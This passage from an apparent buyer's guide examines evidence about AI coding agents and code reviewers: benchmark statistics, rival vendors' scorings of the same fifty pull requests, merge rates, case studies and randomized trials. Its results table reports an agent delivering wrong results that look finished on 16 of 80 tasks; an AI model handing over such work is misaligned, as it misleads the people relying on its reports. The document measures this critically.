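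Larkfield did set a margin, of ten percentage points, but its test was too small. The formula for shared faults also works here if the squared difference is replaced by the squared distance between the margin and the true result. If the tool were exactly as good as the seniors and differed from them on 35% of faults, Larkfield would need about 275 faults for an 80% chance of confirming non-inferiority. With 200, the chance was about two in three. If the tool were five points behind, which Larkfield would accept, Larkfield would need about 1,100 faults for the same 80% chance.

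Larkfield can't find that many, but it could add faults from earlier years. It shouldn't widen the margin now that it has seen the results.

### Larkfield's results

The earlier comparison of the tool with the senior engineers treated their reviews as independent, which gave an interval from 17 points behind to 1 ahead. But both reviewed the same 200 faults. Suppose the seniors alone caught 43 and the tool alone caught 27, so they differed on 35%. The paired interval is:

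difference ± 1.96 √[(share on which they differ − difference²) / *n*]

This interval runs from 16 points behind to level. It is slightly narrower than before but still extends beyond the ten-point margin, so the claim about fault-finding remains undecided.

The claim about wrong comments does too. If a comment counts as wrong when either grader objects to it, the tool makes 0.96 more wrong comments per pull request than the seniors, just under the limit of one. But the graders read only 100 comments from each side, and the interval runs from about 0.66 to 1.26.

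Larkfield also ran its coding agent three times on each of 80 tasks. The agent passed the tests in all three runs on 42 tasks, in one or two runs on 24, and in none on 14. In the table below, Larkfield weights the pass rates by how common each kind of work is. The failure counts are unweighted and come from the first run, in which 56 patches passed. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

With this many rows, some differences will look large by chance. Larkfield therefore decided before the test which results would be the main ones, and treats the others as reasons to investigate further.

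| | Coding agent | AI code reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.1, in the vendor's harness | 4.2, with default settings |
| Test set | 80 tasks drawn from 3,600 changes | 200 pull requests with a serious fault, 200 ordinary ones |
| Runs | 3 per task | 1 per pull request |
| Main result | Passes the tests in 74% of runs (66% to 82%) | Catches 62% of faults (55% to 68%) |
| Compared with senior engineers | Not tested | 8 points behind (16 behind to level); the margin is 10 |
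| Consistency | Passes at least once in three runs on 86% of tasks, every time on 58% | Not tested |
| Code quality | Engineers accept 14 of 28 working patches, and 21 of 28 human ones | Does not apply |
| No result | 5 of 80 tasks | 3 of 400 pull requests |
| Wrong result that looks finished | 16 of 80 tasks | Does not apply |
| Damage to other code | 6 of 80 tasks | Does not apply |
| Security flaw | 4 of 56 working patches | Does not apply |
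| Missed severe bugs | Does not apply | 76 of 200, including 18 of 30 critical ones; seniors missed 60, including 4 critical |
| False alarms | Does not apply | 1.14 wrong comments per ordinary pull request; seniors made 0.18 |
| Time lost to correction | 11 hours on 14 rejected patches | About 137 hours a year reading wrong comments |
| Verdict | No claim about seniority tested | Undecided on both parts of the claim |

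## One set of fifty pull requests, scored by rival vendors

Greptile made the AI reviewer that caught 41 of 50 known bugs (82%, with an interval of 69% to 90%). Two competitors later scored it at 45% and 36% on the same 50 pull requests. Both scores are far below the interval, which doesn't account for scorers using different criteria for what counts as a bug or as finding one. Enough of the material is public to trace the causes of much of the gap.

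### Three scorings

Greptile's *AI Code Review Evaluation (2025)* replayed ten past bugs from each of five open-source projects: Sentry, Cal.com, Grafana, Keycloak and Discourse. In one of the Sentry bugs, the code skipped a sampling rate of 0.0 because Python treats zero as false.

Five tools reviewed the pull requests with their default settings. A tool got credit if it commented on the faulty code and explained the impact. Greptile ignored all other comments, so a tool could make hundreds of them without lowering its score. Greptile rated its own tool's noise as "high". It called the result "an independent evaluation", though it had picked the bugs, run the tools and judged the comments, and its own product won.

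Augment Code adopted the set in December 2025. Utture, who leads engineering for Augment's reviewer, found that many of the pull requests contained several real issues, but Greptile had listed only one for each. Augment added golden comments after reading the changes and "validating them against tool outputs". It also began counting false alarms.

Tenki, which sells reviews at $1 each, published its scoring in May 2026. Elsayed, in *How we benchmark AI code reviewers*, describes a list of 122 bugs in the same 50 pull requests. Three language models vote on whether a tool caught each bug, and the majority decides. Tenki's tool came first with 84 bugs, but Elsayed acknowledges that it catches more by commenting more, and that its precision is only 30%.

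| Tool | Greptile's scoring: bugs caught, of 50 | Augment's scoring: recall | Augment's scoring: precision | Tenki's scoring: bugs caught, of 122 | Tenki's scoring: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greptile | 41 (82%) | 45% | 45% | 44 (36%) | 16% |
| Cursor | 29 (58%) | 41% | 60% | 39 (32%) | 51% |
| Copilot | 27 (54%) | 34% | 20% | 30 (25%) | 19% |
| CodeRabbit | 22 (44%) | 43% | 36% | 35 (29%) | 25% |
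| Graphite | 3 (6%) | – | – | 4 (3%) | 50% |
| Augment | – | 55% | 65% | – | – |
| Claude Code | – | 51% | 23% | – | – |
| Codex | – | 29% | 68% | – | – |
| Tenki | – | – | – | 84 (69%) | 30% |
| Devin | – | – | – | 44 (36%) | 47% |

### Why Greptile fell from 82% to 36%

Tenki's scoring is the most useful for explaining why the scores differ, because Tenki reused the comments that Greptile's tool had left in July 2025, so only the scoring had changed. Elsayed also counted the pull requests in which each tool caught at least one bug. Greptile's tool did so in 31 of 50, ten fewer than in Greptile's own scoring.

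The longer list can't explain that drop, because it includes the original bugs and a tool only had to catch one bug in a pull request to get credit. The two companies' written rules were also nearly identical. Unless some of the old comments had gone missing, Greptile's grader must have accepted comments that Tenki's judges rejected. The other four tools' scores hardly changed, with Cursor going from 29 to 30, CodeRabbit from 22 to 24, Copilot from 27 to 24 and Graphite from 3 to 4, as you would expect if the grader had been generous to Greptile, perhaps unintentionally. But Tenki's judges may have been too harsh, since Tenki is a competitor and hasn't published their prompts. The comments are still on GitHub, so someone with no stake could settle this by reading them.

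With the same comments and judges, Greptile caught at least one bug in 62% of the pull requests but only 36% of the 122 bugs. So about 20 points of the 46-point fall came from the judging and 26 from counting every bug on the longer list.

Elsayed fairly argues that a reviewer shouldn't get full marks for finding one bug out of nine. But the short list has an advantage, because somebody later had to fix every bug on it. The extra entries and the severity labels depend on the judgment of whoever compiled the list. Greptile's percentages imply that it rated 12 of its 50 bugs critical, while Tenki rated only 7 of 122 critical.

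Tenki's lead comes almost entirely from pull requests with several bugs. It caught at least one bug in 32 pull requests, and Greptile did so in 31. Beyond the first bug in each, Tenki caught 52 more and Greptile caught 13. Tenki's tool may be more thorough, but the company identified the extra bugs itself, and Elsayed doesn't explain how. Utture also doesn't say which tools' outputs Augment used, which can matter a lot.

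Suppose two tools each make 60 comments and find 25 of the 50 bugs on a list, plus 20 real bugs that aren't on it. One tool's vendor checks only its own tool's comments and adds those 20 bugs to the list. That tool's recall rises to 45 out of 70, or 64%, and its precision is 75%. The rival's recall falls to 36%, and its precision is 42% because its own 20 unlisted bugs count as false alarms. The two tools are equally good, and every bug the vendor added is real. The vendor could have avoided the problem by checking both tools' comments before adding any bugs.

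### Versions and tuning

Tenki ran its own tool and Devin in April 2026, but the other products in its comparison were nine-month-old versions. Devin caught 44 bugs, no more than the old Greptile, so newer products don't automatically do better on this list. But the table doesn't show how Tenki compares with the current version of Greptile.

Product changes may also explain why Augment put Greptile's precision at 45% while Tenki put it at 16%. Greptile could have changed its tool between July and December so that it posted fewer comments, or Augment's list could have matched more of the tool's comments. The published figures don't distinguish between these explanations.

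Tuning is harder to detect. The bugs and the tools' comments have been public since July 2025, so a vendor can tune its product to them without intending to cheat. Qodo's *AI Code Review Benchmarks* notes that CodeRabbit tuned its use of GPT-5.1 against failures it had seen on its own set of 25 hard pull requests. This is ordinary engineering, but it makes a score on those 25 a poor guide to performance on other pull requests. There is no public evidence that Augment or Tenki tuned their tools to the 50. Testing the tools on a fresh set of pull requests would help check, since a tuned tool's score should drop more than its rivals' scores.

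### Martian's two benchmarks

In February 2026, the AI research company Martian launched *Code Review Bench*, a benchmark meant to stop vendors from scoring their own tools. It has an offline part and an online part.

The offline part uses the same 50 pull requests, with golden comments and an LLM judge. Qodo, another vendor of AI reviewers, pointed out that the dataset was a competitor's internal benchmark. The blogger shmulc reports in *Stop “Vibe Merging”* that Augment led the early offline results with an F1 of 53.8%, ahead of Cursor at 44.9%. So an outside party with its own judge also ranked Augment first, but Augment had helped develop the answers used in the test.

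Qodo's own placing shows how much the set-up matters. According to shmulc, it rose from fifth to second after a rerun, because the original run had used an outdated and incorrect configuration. The correction was reasonable, but a vendor has more reason to look for such mistakes when it places fifth than when it places first. CodeRabbit's *Framework for evaluating AI code review tools* warns of a less innocent problem, in which a tester configures a competitor's tool badly.

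The online part avoids old pull requests. Martian collects recent public ones on which an AI reviewer has commented, and a language model analyses each in three steps:

1. It lists the suggestions that the reviewer made.
2. It reads the later commits and lists what the developer fixed.
3. It matches the suggestions to the fixes.

"Precision" is then the share of suggestions that match a fix, and "recall" is the share of fixes that the reviewer had suggested, so neither number means what it does in a test with a list of known bugs. A tool can't have memorised these pull requests, and the results reflect what developers do with its comments at work.

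### What a later code change can't show

Suppose a pull request contains ten bugs. The AI reviewer reports two, the developer fixes both, and nobody notices the other eight. Martian's method would give the reviewer 100% precision and 100% recall, although it found only a fifth of the bugs. If a colleague then finds three more and the developer fixes those too, the reviewer's recall drops to 40%, even though its comments are the same. A tool's measured recall therefore tends to be higher on pull requests that nobody else checks.

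Many public projects may be like that. Plushcap's *Code Review Bench*, a summary of Martian's analysis of over 500,000 pull requests, describes some projects with substantial human involvement and others with hardly any. In the second kind, a coding agent may be applying the reviewer's suggestions, so a high score could mean only that one program acts on another's output.

Developers also ignore good advice. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) reports that 60% of valid human comments led to changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. The least experienced developers acted on comments five times as often as the most experienced. The tools in that study are old, but if the pattern still holds, a reviewer used mainly by beginners will get a higher "precision" than an identical one used by senior engineers.

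The opposite mistake, crediting a comment that doesn't deserve it, is probably rarer but worse. In *False positive identification rate*, a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, iabervon (2026) worries about false alarms so convincing that developers act on them and put bugs into working code. Martian would count each of those as a success. Developers may also change a line for reasons unrelated to the comment, as *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* cautions about its own measure of adoption. Martian's matching by meaning should exclude some of these changes, but not a fix the developer was going to make anyway.

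Martian concedes much of this. According to Qodo's summary of the methodology, Martian calls the two figures proxies and says direct comparisons between tools are unreliable, because each tool works for different users on different code.

### Everybody's first place

At least four vendors have announced that they came first on Martian's benchmark.

Baz advertised first place in precision on launch day. In *Baz #1 in Precision in independent Code Review Bench*, Eisenkot (2026) added that benchmarks have error bars. According to shmulc, Baz had 70.9% precision and an F1 of 52.5% online, but from only 790 pull requests. CodeRabbit, which also advertised first place, had nearly 300,000 pull requests, and its F1 of 51.2% was the best among tools with at least 3,000.

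Qodo first announced that it led on the "toughest bugs", with 85.7% recall and an F1 of 70.6%. A tool would get those figures by finding six of seven bugs and making four unmatched comments, so the subset may have been tiny. Qodo later announced first place overall with an F1 of 64.3%, but that score belonged to Qodo Extended, which was still a research preview. The production version came fourth, with 47.9%.

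On 30 July, Greptile published *Greptile Ranks #1 on Martian's AI Code Review Benchmark* (Everett Butler, 2026), which reported an online F1 of 60.8% for Greptile and between 57.5% and 59.4% for the next four tools. CodeRabbit ranked fifth but had slightly higher recall than Greptile.

These claims can all be true, because there are many ways to rank first. Martian's online dashboard lets anyone filter results by language, type of project, type of pull request, severity and size, and change the weight given to recall. There are also two benchmarks, and their rankings keep changing. CodeAnt AI's *Martian Unbiased OSS Benchmark* advertises "#1 of 20 tools" for detecting security patches, where CodeAnt is tied with Qodo Extended. Every recall figure listed there is 33.3%, 66.7% or 100%, which suggests there were only three bugs to find. Another chart on the page has the same "#1" label but shows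 Qodo Extended ahead by 12 points.

Martian has less reason to favour anyone. According to Butler, it says it doesn't train models or sell coding tools and has no stake in who wins. But it does have commercial interests. AIwire (2023) carried its announcement of $9 million from investors including NEA, Prosus Ventures and General Catalyst, and its first product was a router, software that chooses which language model should handle a request. Martian's *Understanding Intelligence* says the company makes money from "products that scale with global LLM usage". It gains if companies use more AI, including AI reviewers, and the vendors it ranks are potential customers. It also made Baz the default reviewer for one of its own repositories, according to shmulc. None of this is evidence of bias, and it is a much weaker conflict than ranking one's own product. A buyer might still ask whether Martian's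 investors own shares in any of the ranked companies.

### Why vendors win their own tests

In February 2026, DeepSource surveyed the benchmarks that sellers of AI reviewers had published. The survey, *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins* (Jai, 2026), found that every vendor had ranked its own product first. Macroscope ranked itself first on 118 bugs from 45 codebases, and Entelligence did the same on 67 bugs from the five projects Greptile had used. Propel used Augment's dataset and reported an F1 of 64% for its own product, above the 59% that Augment had reported for itself.

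Vendors could produce this pattern without rigging anything, since a company that loses its own test is unlikely to publish the result. Jai also notes that a benchmark involves dozens of small decisions, which its designers will tend to make in ways that suit their product.

Qodo made one such decision when it counted violations of coding rules as issues in its benchmark. According to *How we built a real-world benchmark for AI code review*, the company took 100 merged pull requests from eight projects and had a language model break the projects' coding rules in them, then add one to three functional bugs to each. After checking, the list had 580 issues. At most 300 can be the injected functional bugs, so at least 280 are rule violations or flaws that were already there. A tool that finds bugs but leaves coding rules to a linter would do badly. Qodo, which sells a system for enforcing such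 rules, came first with an F1 of 60.1%.

Every tool did at least have access to the rules, and a comment had to identify the right issue in the right place. Jai objected that Qodo hadn't published the list of injected bugs. Outsiders seem to have gained access since then, because GitLab tested its own reviewer against all 580 issues in May. On the same reviews, GitLab's tool scored 50.5% when a comment only had to be in the right place and 45.2% when the comment also had to describe the right problem.

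DeepSource is also a vendor, as Jai says openly, and its *Benchmarks* ranks its own tool first. The design is better than most. It uses 165 code samples based on real security flaws, about half of them already repaired, and the LLM judge wasn't told which tool it was scoring. DeepSource found 60 of the 82 unrepaired flaws with no false alarms, for an F1 of 84.5%. Cursor found 72 with 25 false alarms, for an F1 of 80.5%. But if recall gets four times the weight of precision, as some security researchers would prefer, Cursor scores 85% and DeepSource 77%.

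### What a buyer can take from them

A vendor's scores are usually most believable for other companies' products. Greptile, Augment and Tenki all ranked Cursor above Copilot, though none of them gains much from doing so. Cursor caught more bugs in all three scorings, and its precision was far higher in the two that measured it. The three results aren't fully independent, because they used the same pull requests and Tenki reused Greptile's reviews, but one vendor's answer list is unlikely to explain the agreement. The products have changed since, so the result justifies little more than putting Cursor on a shortlist.

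The tables also show roughly how many comments the tools left. Graphite left eight across the 50 pull requests in Greptile's test, while Greptile and Tenki each left more than 280 in the reviews that Elsayed scored. A team that already ignores half its automated warnings can use these counts to rule out some products. The rankings include no engineers, so they can't show whether any tool performs like a senior engineer.

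The individual comments may be more useful to a buyer than the scores. Cal.com is scheduling software, so its ten pull requests are fairly close to Larkfield's work on dental bookings. Two of Larkfield's engineers could read each tool's comments on those ten in an afternoon, then choose which tools to try on the company's own 400 pull requests.

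## Usage figures and customer case studies

Much of the evidence on vendors' websites comes from ordinary use of the product. Vendors report how often engineers accept a tool's comments or merge its changes, and what satisfied customers think of it. Unlike a vendor-run benchmark, this evidence has no list of bugs and no rule for scoring them. To judge it, a reader has to work out what the vendor counted, who judged the results and what they were compared with.

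### Anthropic's figures for Code Review

When Anthropic launched its Code Review tool in March 2026, it reported that 54% of its own pull requests now got substantive review comments, up from 16% before it used the tool. It also reported that its engineers had marked less than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect.

The 54% is the share of pull requests that received substantive comments, so it doesn't measure how many bugs were found. Anthropic doesn't say who decided which comments were substantive. If the tool's own comments count, as they presumably do, a tool could reach 100% by leaving a comment judged substantive on every pull request. The 16% comes from a period when reviewers only skimmed many pull requests, so it doesn't show what careful human reviewers would have achieved.

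The rate also depends on the size of the changes. Code Review had findings on 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, but on only 31% of those with fewer than 50. If a team's share of large changes rose from a fifth to a half, and the rest were small, the share of its pull requests with findings would rise from 42% to 58% without any improvement in the tool. The 54% is therefore decent evidence that the tool comments on many changes that busy colleagues had let through without comment, but weak evidence about how many of those changes had real faults.

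The other figure depends on how often engineers mark wrong findings. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 findings and engineers mark 9 (0.9%) as wrong. If they mark only one in ten of the wrong findings, 90 (9%) are actually wrong.

Engineers have little reason to mark comments. In the product Anthropic sells, each comment has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but clicking them changes nothing on the pull request, according to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation. Anthropic doesn't say whether the figure of less than 1% came from these buttons.

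A vendor could easily estimate how many findings are wrong by having engineers check a random 100 of the 991 unmarked ones. If 8 of those were wrong, the estimate for all 1,000 findings would be about 88 wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 50 to 160.

### What developers' silence means

Developers leave most comments from AI reviewers unanswered. For *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 332,693 comments that CodeRabbit's reviewer left in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers replied to 31,073 of them, about 9%, and rejected 56% of those.

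A vendor could truthfully report from this that developers rejected only 5% of the comments, and a rival could report 56%, but neither figure is the error rate. The 5% leaves out every wrong comment that nobody answered. The 56% is probably too high, because developers who agree with a comment may fix the code without replying. Some of the rejected comments were also about coding practices rather than mistakes. Among comments on how the code functioned that got a reply, developers rejected 36% as invalid.

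A resolved comment thread is hardly better evidence that the comment was useful than a lack of reply. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, found that developers had marked 73% of Copilot's comments, 67% of Cursor's and 55% of Codex's as resolved. But a resolved comment may not have led to a fix, since Anthropic's documentation tells users to resolve a thread if they want to dismiss a finding. An unresolved comment may also have been right. In 114 of the 470 discussions of unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues read, the developer had accepted the advice.

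The choice of denominator can also change the result. Augment Code's *Analytics Dashboard* documentation defines the share of positive reactions as thumbs-up divided by all thumbs, which leaves out comments that got no reaction. If 1,000 comments get 30 thumbs up and 9 down, that formula gives 77% approval. Another vendor with the same reactions could divide by all comments and advertise that users had marked less than 1% of them as wrong.

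Reactions are more useful for comparing two versions of one product, because users' clicking habits probably stay about the same. GitHub makes such a comparison in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, reporting that a stronger reasoning model raised the positive feedback rate by 6% but made reviews 16% slower.

None of these figures measures missed bugs. In the invented example, 910 of the 1,000 findings are right. If each describes a different bug, the tool found 76% of the bugs if the code contained 1,200, but only 10% if it contained 9,100. Engineers would have marked the same nine findings as wrong in both cases. GitHub reports that Copilot leaves no comments in 29% of its reviews, but not how many of those changes later turned out to have a fault. This omission is serious because developers seem to notice the gaps. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review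 Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which incomplete AI comments were the most common problem, and 54% of respondents encountered it at least half the time.

### Devin's merge rate

The usual figure for coding agents is the share of their pull requests that teams merge. Cognition's figure for Devin, mentioned earlier, was 67%, up from 34% a year before. Cognition did not give the number of pull requests or say which customers they came from.

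Amplifying, an outside tracker of coding agents' work on public GitHub, reports on its Devin page that developers merged 58,822 of Devin's 83,590 pull requests, or 70.4%, between 24 August and 18 October 2026. That is close to Cognition's rate but doesn't confirm it, because Amplifying can't see private code, where most large companies do their work.

The public rate also changes quickly. Amplifying (2026) measured 60.3% for the previous eight weeks. Devin may have improved by ten points in two months, but its users also changed. The most recent 12,600 or so pull requests came from 1,756 people in the earlier snapshot and 1,220 in the later one. Heavier users may be better at choosing work for Devin.

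Customers can raise an agent's merge rate a lot by giving it suitable tasks. Cognition recommends Devin for clearly specified junior-level tasks, and customers who learn this will stop giving it other kinds. As described earlier, projects merged 84% of several agents' documentation changes but 55% of their performance improvements. At those rates, a team that assigned equal numbers of each would merge about 70%, while a team that assigned nine documentation changes for every performance improvement would merge 81%. Cognition credits part of Devin's rise to a better understanding of large codebases, which is plausible, but the merge rate alone doesn't show how much of the rise came from a better agent rather than better-chosen tasks.

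People may also have fixed the code before merging it. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code and found that about 45% of the merged ones had needed further changes, especially to fix bugs, improve documentation or follow the project's standards. If the same were true of Devin, a 67% merge rate would mean that teams merged about 37% of its pull requests without changes.

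Merged pull requests may not have been reviewed. In Amplifying's count, only 13.1% of Devin's merged pull requests had any recorded review, and some of those reviews came from bots. In a small separate sample, the median time to merge was 23 minutes. Amplifying's *Methodology* warns that its merge rates include developers who merge their own work in projects where they are the only contributor. These developers may have merged a change because they were satisfied with it or because they were in a hurry.

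Review is more common in projects that other people depend on. In Amplifying's small sample, someone other than the author had reviewed 52% of Devin's merged changes in projects that were company-owned or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks), compared with 18% across all projects. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the share of agent pull requests with no review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, slightly below the share for human pull requests. The study calculated a rate for each project before combining them, so a few projects with thousands of unreviewed changes couldn't dominate the result. A vendor quoting a merge rate should say which kind of project it comes from.

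Merge rates can also understate agents' performance, because projects sometimes reject good changes, for example when someone else has already fixed the problem. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a finding that only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. *Who Finishes the Job?* also tracked merged agent changes and found that 4.5% needed a confirmed fix within 30 days. The agent that made the original change wrote about 70% of those fixes. Since a merged fix counts as another merged pull request, an agent that breaks something and then repairs it gets credit twice.

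An agent's merge rate should also be compared with the human rate in the same projects. In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, the merge rate for pull requests that disclosed an agent's involvement was less than three percentage points below the human rate overall, but ten points below it when compared within the same project.

Critics of AI tools can misuse merge rates as easily as vendors can. Qodo reported from a survey that 80% of pull requests get no human comments when AI review is on. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, took this as a claim that AI reviewers can manage without people, and compared 281 pull requests that only bots had reviewed with 1,176 that only people had. Projects merged 45% of the bot-reviewed pull requests and 68% of the human-reviewed ones. Both Qodo's figure and the lower merge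 rate are poor evidence about whether AI reviewers can manage without people. A person can read a change and approve it without commenting. Maintainers may not bother to review changes they don't want, which would lower the merge rate for bot-only reviews, and a reviewer that stops bad changes should lower it too.

### Three customer stories

The Mercedes-Benz story mentioned earlier, in which Devin cut an eight-month modernisation project to eight days, came from Cognition in spring 2026. *How's Cognition doing these days?*, an outside business profile by New Market Pitch, adds that the eight months was an estimate, that Devin analysed more than 200,000 lines of COBOL (an old language still common in business systems), and that the work took place during a four-week pilot.

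The other two stories are from CodeRabbit's website. One is about Cadent, an advertising technology company, and the other about Regal, which makes AI agents that talk to customers by phone.

| | Mercedes-Benz, using Devin | Cadent, using CodeRabbit | Regal, using CodeRabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | One project | 1,562 pull requests in three months | Not stated |
| How they were chosen | Not stated | All those the tool reviewed | Every pull request |
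| Comparison | An estimate of eight months | Teams that use the tool less, without figures | Regal's own earlier acceptance rate |
| Failures | None reported | 42% of comments not accepted, no reasons given | 53% of comments not accepted, no reasons given |
| Missed bugs | Does not apply | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human hours | Not stated | Nearly two weeks saved, by estimate | Not stated |
| Who measured | Not stated | Cadent tracked production bugs; otherwise unclear | Not stated |
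| Payment or discount | Not stated | Customer is renewing; terms not stated | Not stated |

The biggest gap in the Mercedes-Benz case study is the number of hours people worked. The eight-month figure could come from a careful plan or a guess, and the eight-day figure may leave out the time engineers spent preparing the code and checking the result. An earlier Cognition story has the same problem. One customer's developers took 30 minutes to fix a security vulnerability and Devin took 1.5 minutes, which Cognition called a 20-fold gain. If an engineer spends ten minutes checking each of Devin's fixes, the saving in engineers' time is threefold.

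The Cadent story has the most detail, but its numbers are less impressive when combined. CodeRabbit says the tool saved nearly two weeks of reviewers' time over 1,562 pull requests. If that means 80 working hours, the tool saved about three minutes per pull request. That may still be worth the price, but it hardly matches the story's account of senior engineers stuck in reviews for days.

A Cadent director also says that teams that use CodeRabbit more send fewer bugs to production. This is the most interesting claim in the story because it concerns results rather than activity. But CodeRabbit gives no bug counts, and the teams that adopted the tool eagerly may already have been more careful. If Cadent has bug counts from before each team adopted the tool, publishing them would help show whether the difference comes from the tool or from the teams.

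At Regal, the acceptance rate for CodeRabbit's comments rose from 37% to 47.4%. CodeRabbit attributes part of the rise to an automated loop in which coding agents act on its comments, so the rate doesn't reflect only developers' judgment. Regal accepted just 50.3% of the findings that the tool rated critical. CodeRabbit calls this a strong sign that the comments are useful, but the figure doesn't show why Regal rejected the other half. Those findings may have been false alarms, critical bugs that Regal left unfixed, duplicates, or problems that Regal already knew about. A sample of 50 rejected findings, with the reasons for rejection, would show which explanation is most common.

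### What a case study can prove

One well-documented success can show that an AI reviewer is capable of a task, such as finding a bug that depends on code outside the change. Anthropic gives an example from TrueNAS, which makes storage software. While reviewing a change to TrueNAS's encryption code, Anthropic's tool found an older bug nearby that wiped a store of encryption keys every time the system synchronised.

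An example is stronger when outsiders can inspect it. Anthropic's *Greptile builds truly agentic code review with Claude Agent SDK* describes a bug that Greptile's code review tool found in an open-source NVIDIA project, where anyone can look up the code. The engineer disputed the finding, the tool replied with evidence from similar functions and the code's history, and the engineer conceded. The same story reports a million issues caught per month, but outsiders can't check that figure, and it doesn't show how many of the issues were real.

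What a customer says deserves extra weight when it goes against the vendor's interest. In CodeRabbit's story about testRigor, a software-testing company, the chief executive says the tool may not have sped up reviews much but did improve quality. He had little reason to play down the speed, so his view on quality is more believable, though it is still an impression. According to the story, testRigor also evaluated more than 15 AI review tools, but CodeRabbit didn't print the results, which would have been better evidence than anything it did print.

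Case studies become useful for prediction when they include costs and failures. Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) partly does this. Cognition asked 126 customers' engineers how long 258 of Devin's sessions would have taken them by hand, then built an AI estimator to predict their answers. About half the predictions were within a factor of two. Cognition discarded sessions whose pull requests nobody merged and tried not to credit Devin with work the user had already done in the instructions.

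It also listed the estimate's weaknesses. The engineers in its video interviews knew they were talking to the vendor, failed sessions might be underrepresented, and the merge filter doesn't catch defects that people discover later. Unlike the Mercedes-Benz story, this information lets a buyer adjust the estimate, for instance by subtracting the hours its own engineers spend on later fixes.

### Questions for a vendor

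Larkfield's head of engineering can send these questions to any vendor whose evidence consists of usage figures and stories:

| Question | An answer that helps | An answer that leaves the claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| How many findings did engineers mark right, mark wrong and leave unmarked? | All three counts, with a check of a random sample of unmarked findings. Larkfield can estimate the error rate. | Only the share marked wrong, or only the share of thumbs that point up. The error rate is unknown. |
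| Which bugs turned up later in changes the tool had reviewed? | A count, with the period covered. This gives a minimum number of misses. | "Customers tell us it catches everything." Nobody has looked for misses. |
| What share of the agent's pull requests did teams merge unchanged, after a human review? | Separate rates for edited and unedited changes, with the human rate in the same projects. | One overall merge rate. It may reflect easy tasks, repairs or no review. |
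| How many merged changes did someone fix or undo within 30 days? | Rates for agents and people in the same projects. Larkfield can estimate the cost of later repairs. | "Merged means the customer was happy." |
| What did this customer try that failed? | A list of every task in a set period, including abandoned ones. The success rate means something. | Only the successes. The story shows that the result is possible, not that it is likely. |
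| Where does the human time come from? | Records of similar work, or an estimate from before the project by someone with no stake in it. | An estimate that the vendor made afterwards. Larkfield should ignore the multiple. |
| How many hours did people spend on instructions, checking and repair? | Hours for the customer's staff and the vendor's. Larkfield can calculate a net saving. | Only the agent's running time. The saving could be small or negative. |
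| Did the customer get a discount, free use or help from your engineers? | The terms. If the vendor's engineers did the set-up, Larkfield should budget for the same help. | No answer. Larkfield should assume the customer had some reason to be generous. |
| Can we talk to a customer who stopped using the tool? | A name. The reasons for leaving may or may not apply to Larkfield. | Only a list of satisfied customers. Larkfield should look for former ones itself. |

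A vendor may have honest reasons for not answering a question about missed bugs. It often can't see which bugs turn up later in a customer's private code, and customers may forbid it to discuss their failures. It's reasonable for a vendor to say it doesn't know, but then it can't also claim that its tool catches as many bugs as a senior engineer.

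## Trials in working teams

Larkfield's coding agent passes the tests in 74% of its runs, but the company doesn't know whether buying it would get software to dental clinics sooner. If the agent saves an engineer two hours of writing code, but she spends an hour explaining the task and an hour and a half correcting the result, she loses half an hour on a task that a benchmark would count as a success. A trial can detect this because it compares work done with the tool to similar work done without it, measuring the time taken, the quality and the amount of work finished.

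A trial can test the vendor's claim of seniority only indirectly, by checking what should follow if the claim is true. A senior engineer's code usually passes review with few changes and seldom needs repairs later, so if an agent works at that level, its team shouldn't lose the time it saves to extra review and repairs.

### What to assign at random

In a randomized trial, chance decides which engineers can use the tool, or which tasks they can use it for. If engineers choose for themselves, the keen users may have been faster to begin with, so comparing them with non-users can mislead. When random assignment isn't possible, researchers can compare firms that adopted the tool at different times.

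| What the trial compares | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks, assigned at random | Each person does both kinds of task, so a few people are enough | People can hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI |
| People, assigned at random | People use the tool on whatever work they like | The comparison group may use other AI tools |
| Teams, assigned at random | Includes effects on reviewers and other colleagues | Most companies have too few teams |
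| Firms that adopt at different times | Covers a lot of ordinary work, and nobody has to give up AI | Firms choose when to adopt |

Assigning AI to only some tasks can also hide delays in code review. If AI lets engineers write code twice as fast on half their tasks, the same reviewers receive more changes and may take longer with all of them. That would slow the tasks done without AI too, so comparing the two groups would not show the full delay.

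In trials that assign people to groups, it is often hard to keep the groups' AI use different. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that gave 400 social scientists two months of Claude Code. In that group, 34% used AI to clean data, but so did 25% of the comparison group. A small difference in use can hide a real effect. If a tool makes its users 20% more productive, but the share of people using it is only ten percentage points higher in one group, the groups' average productivity will differ by only about 2%.

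### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial of AI coding tools, in which METR assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged over a million lines of code.

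The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported their working time, including revisions after review.

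The developers completed 246 tasks, and those done with AI took 19% longer (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues could correct for this because the developers had made their forecasts before the coin flip.

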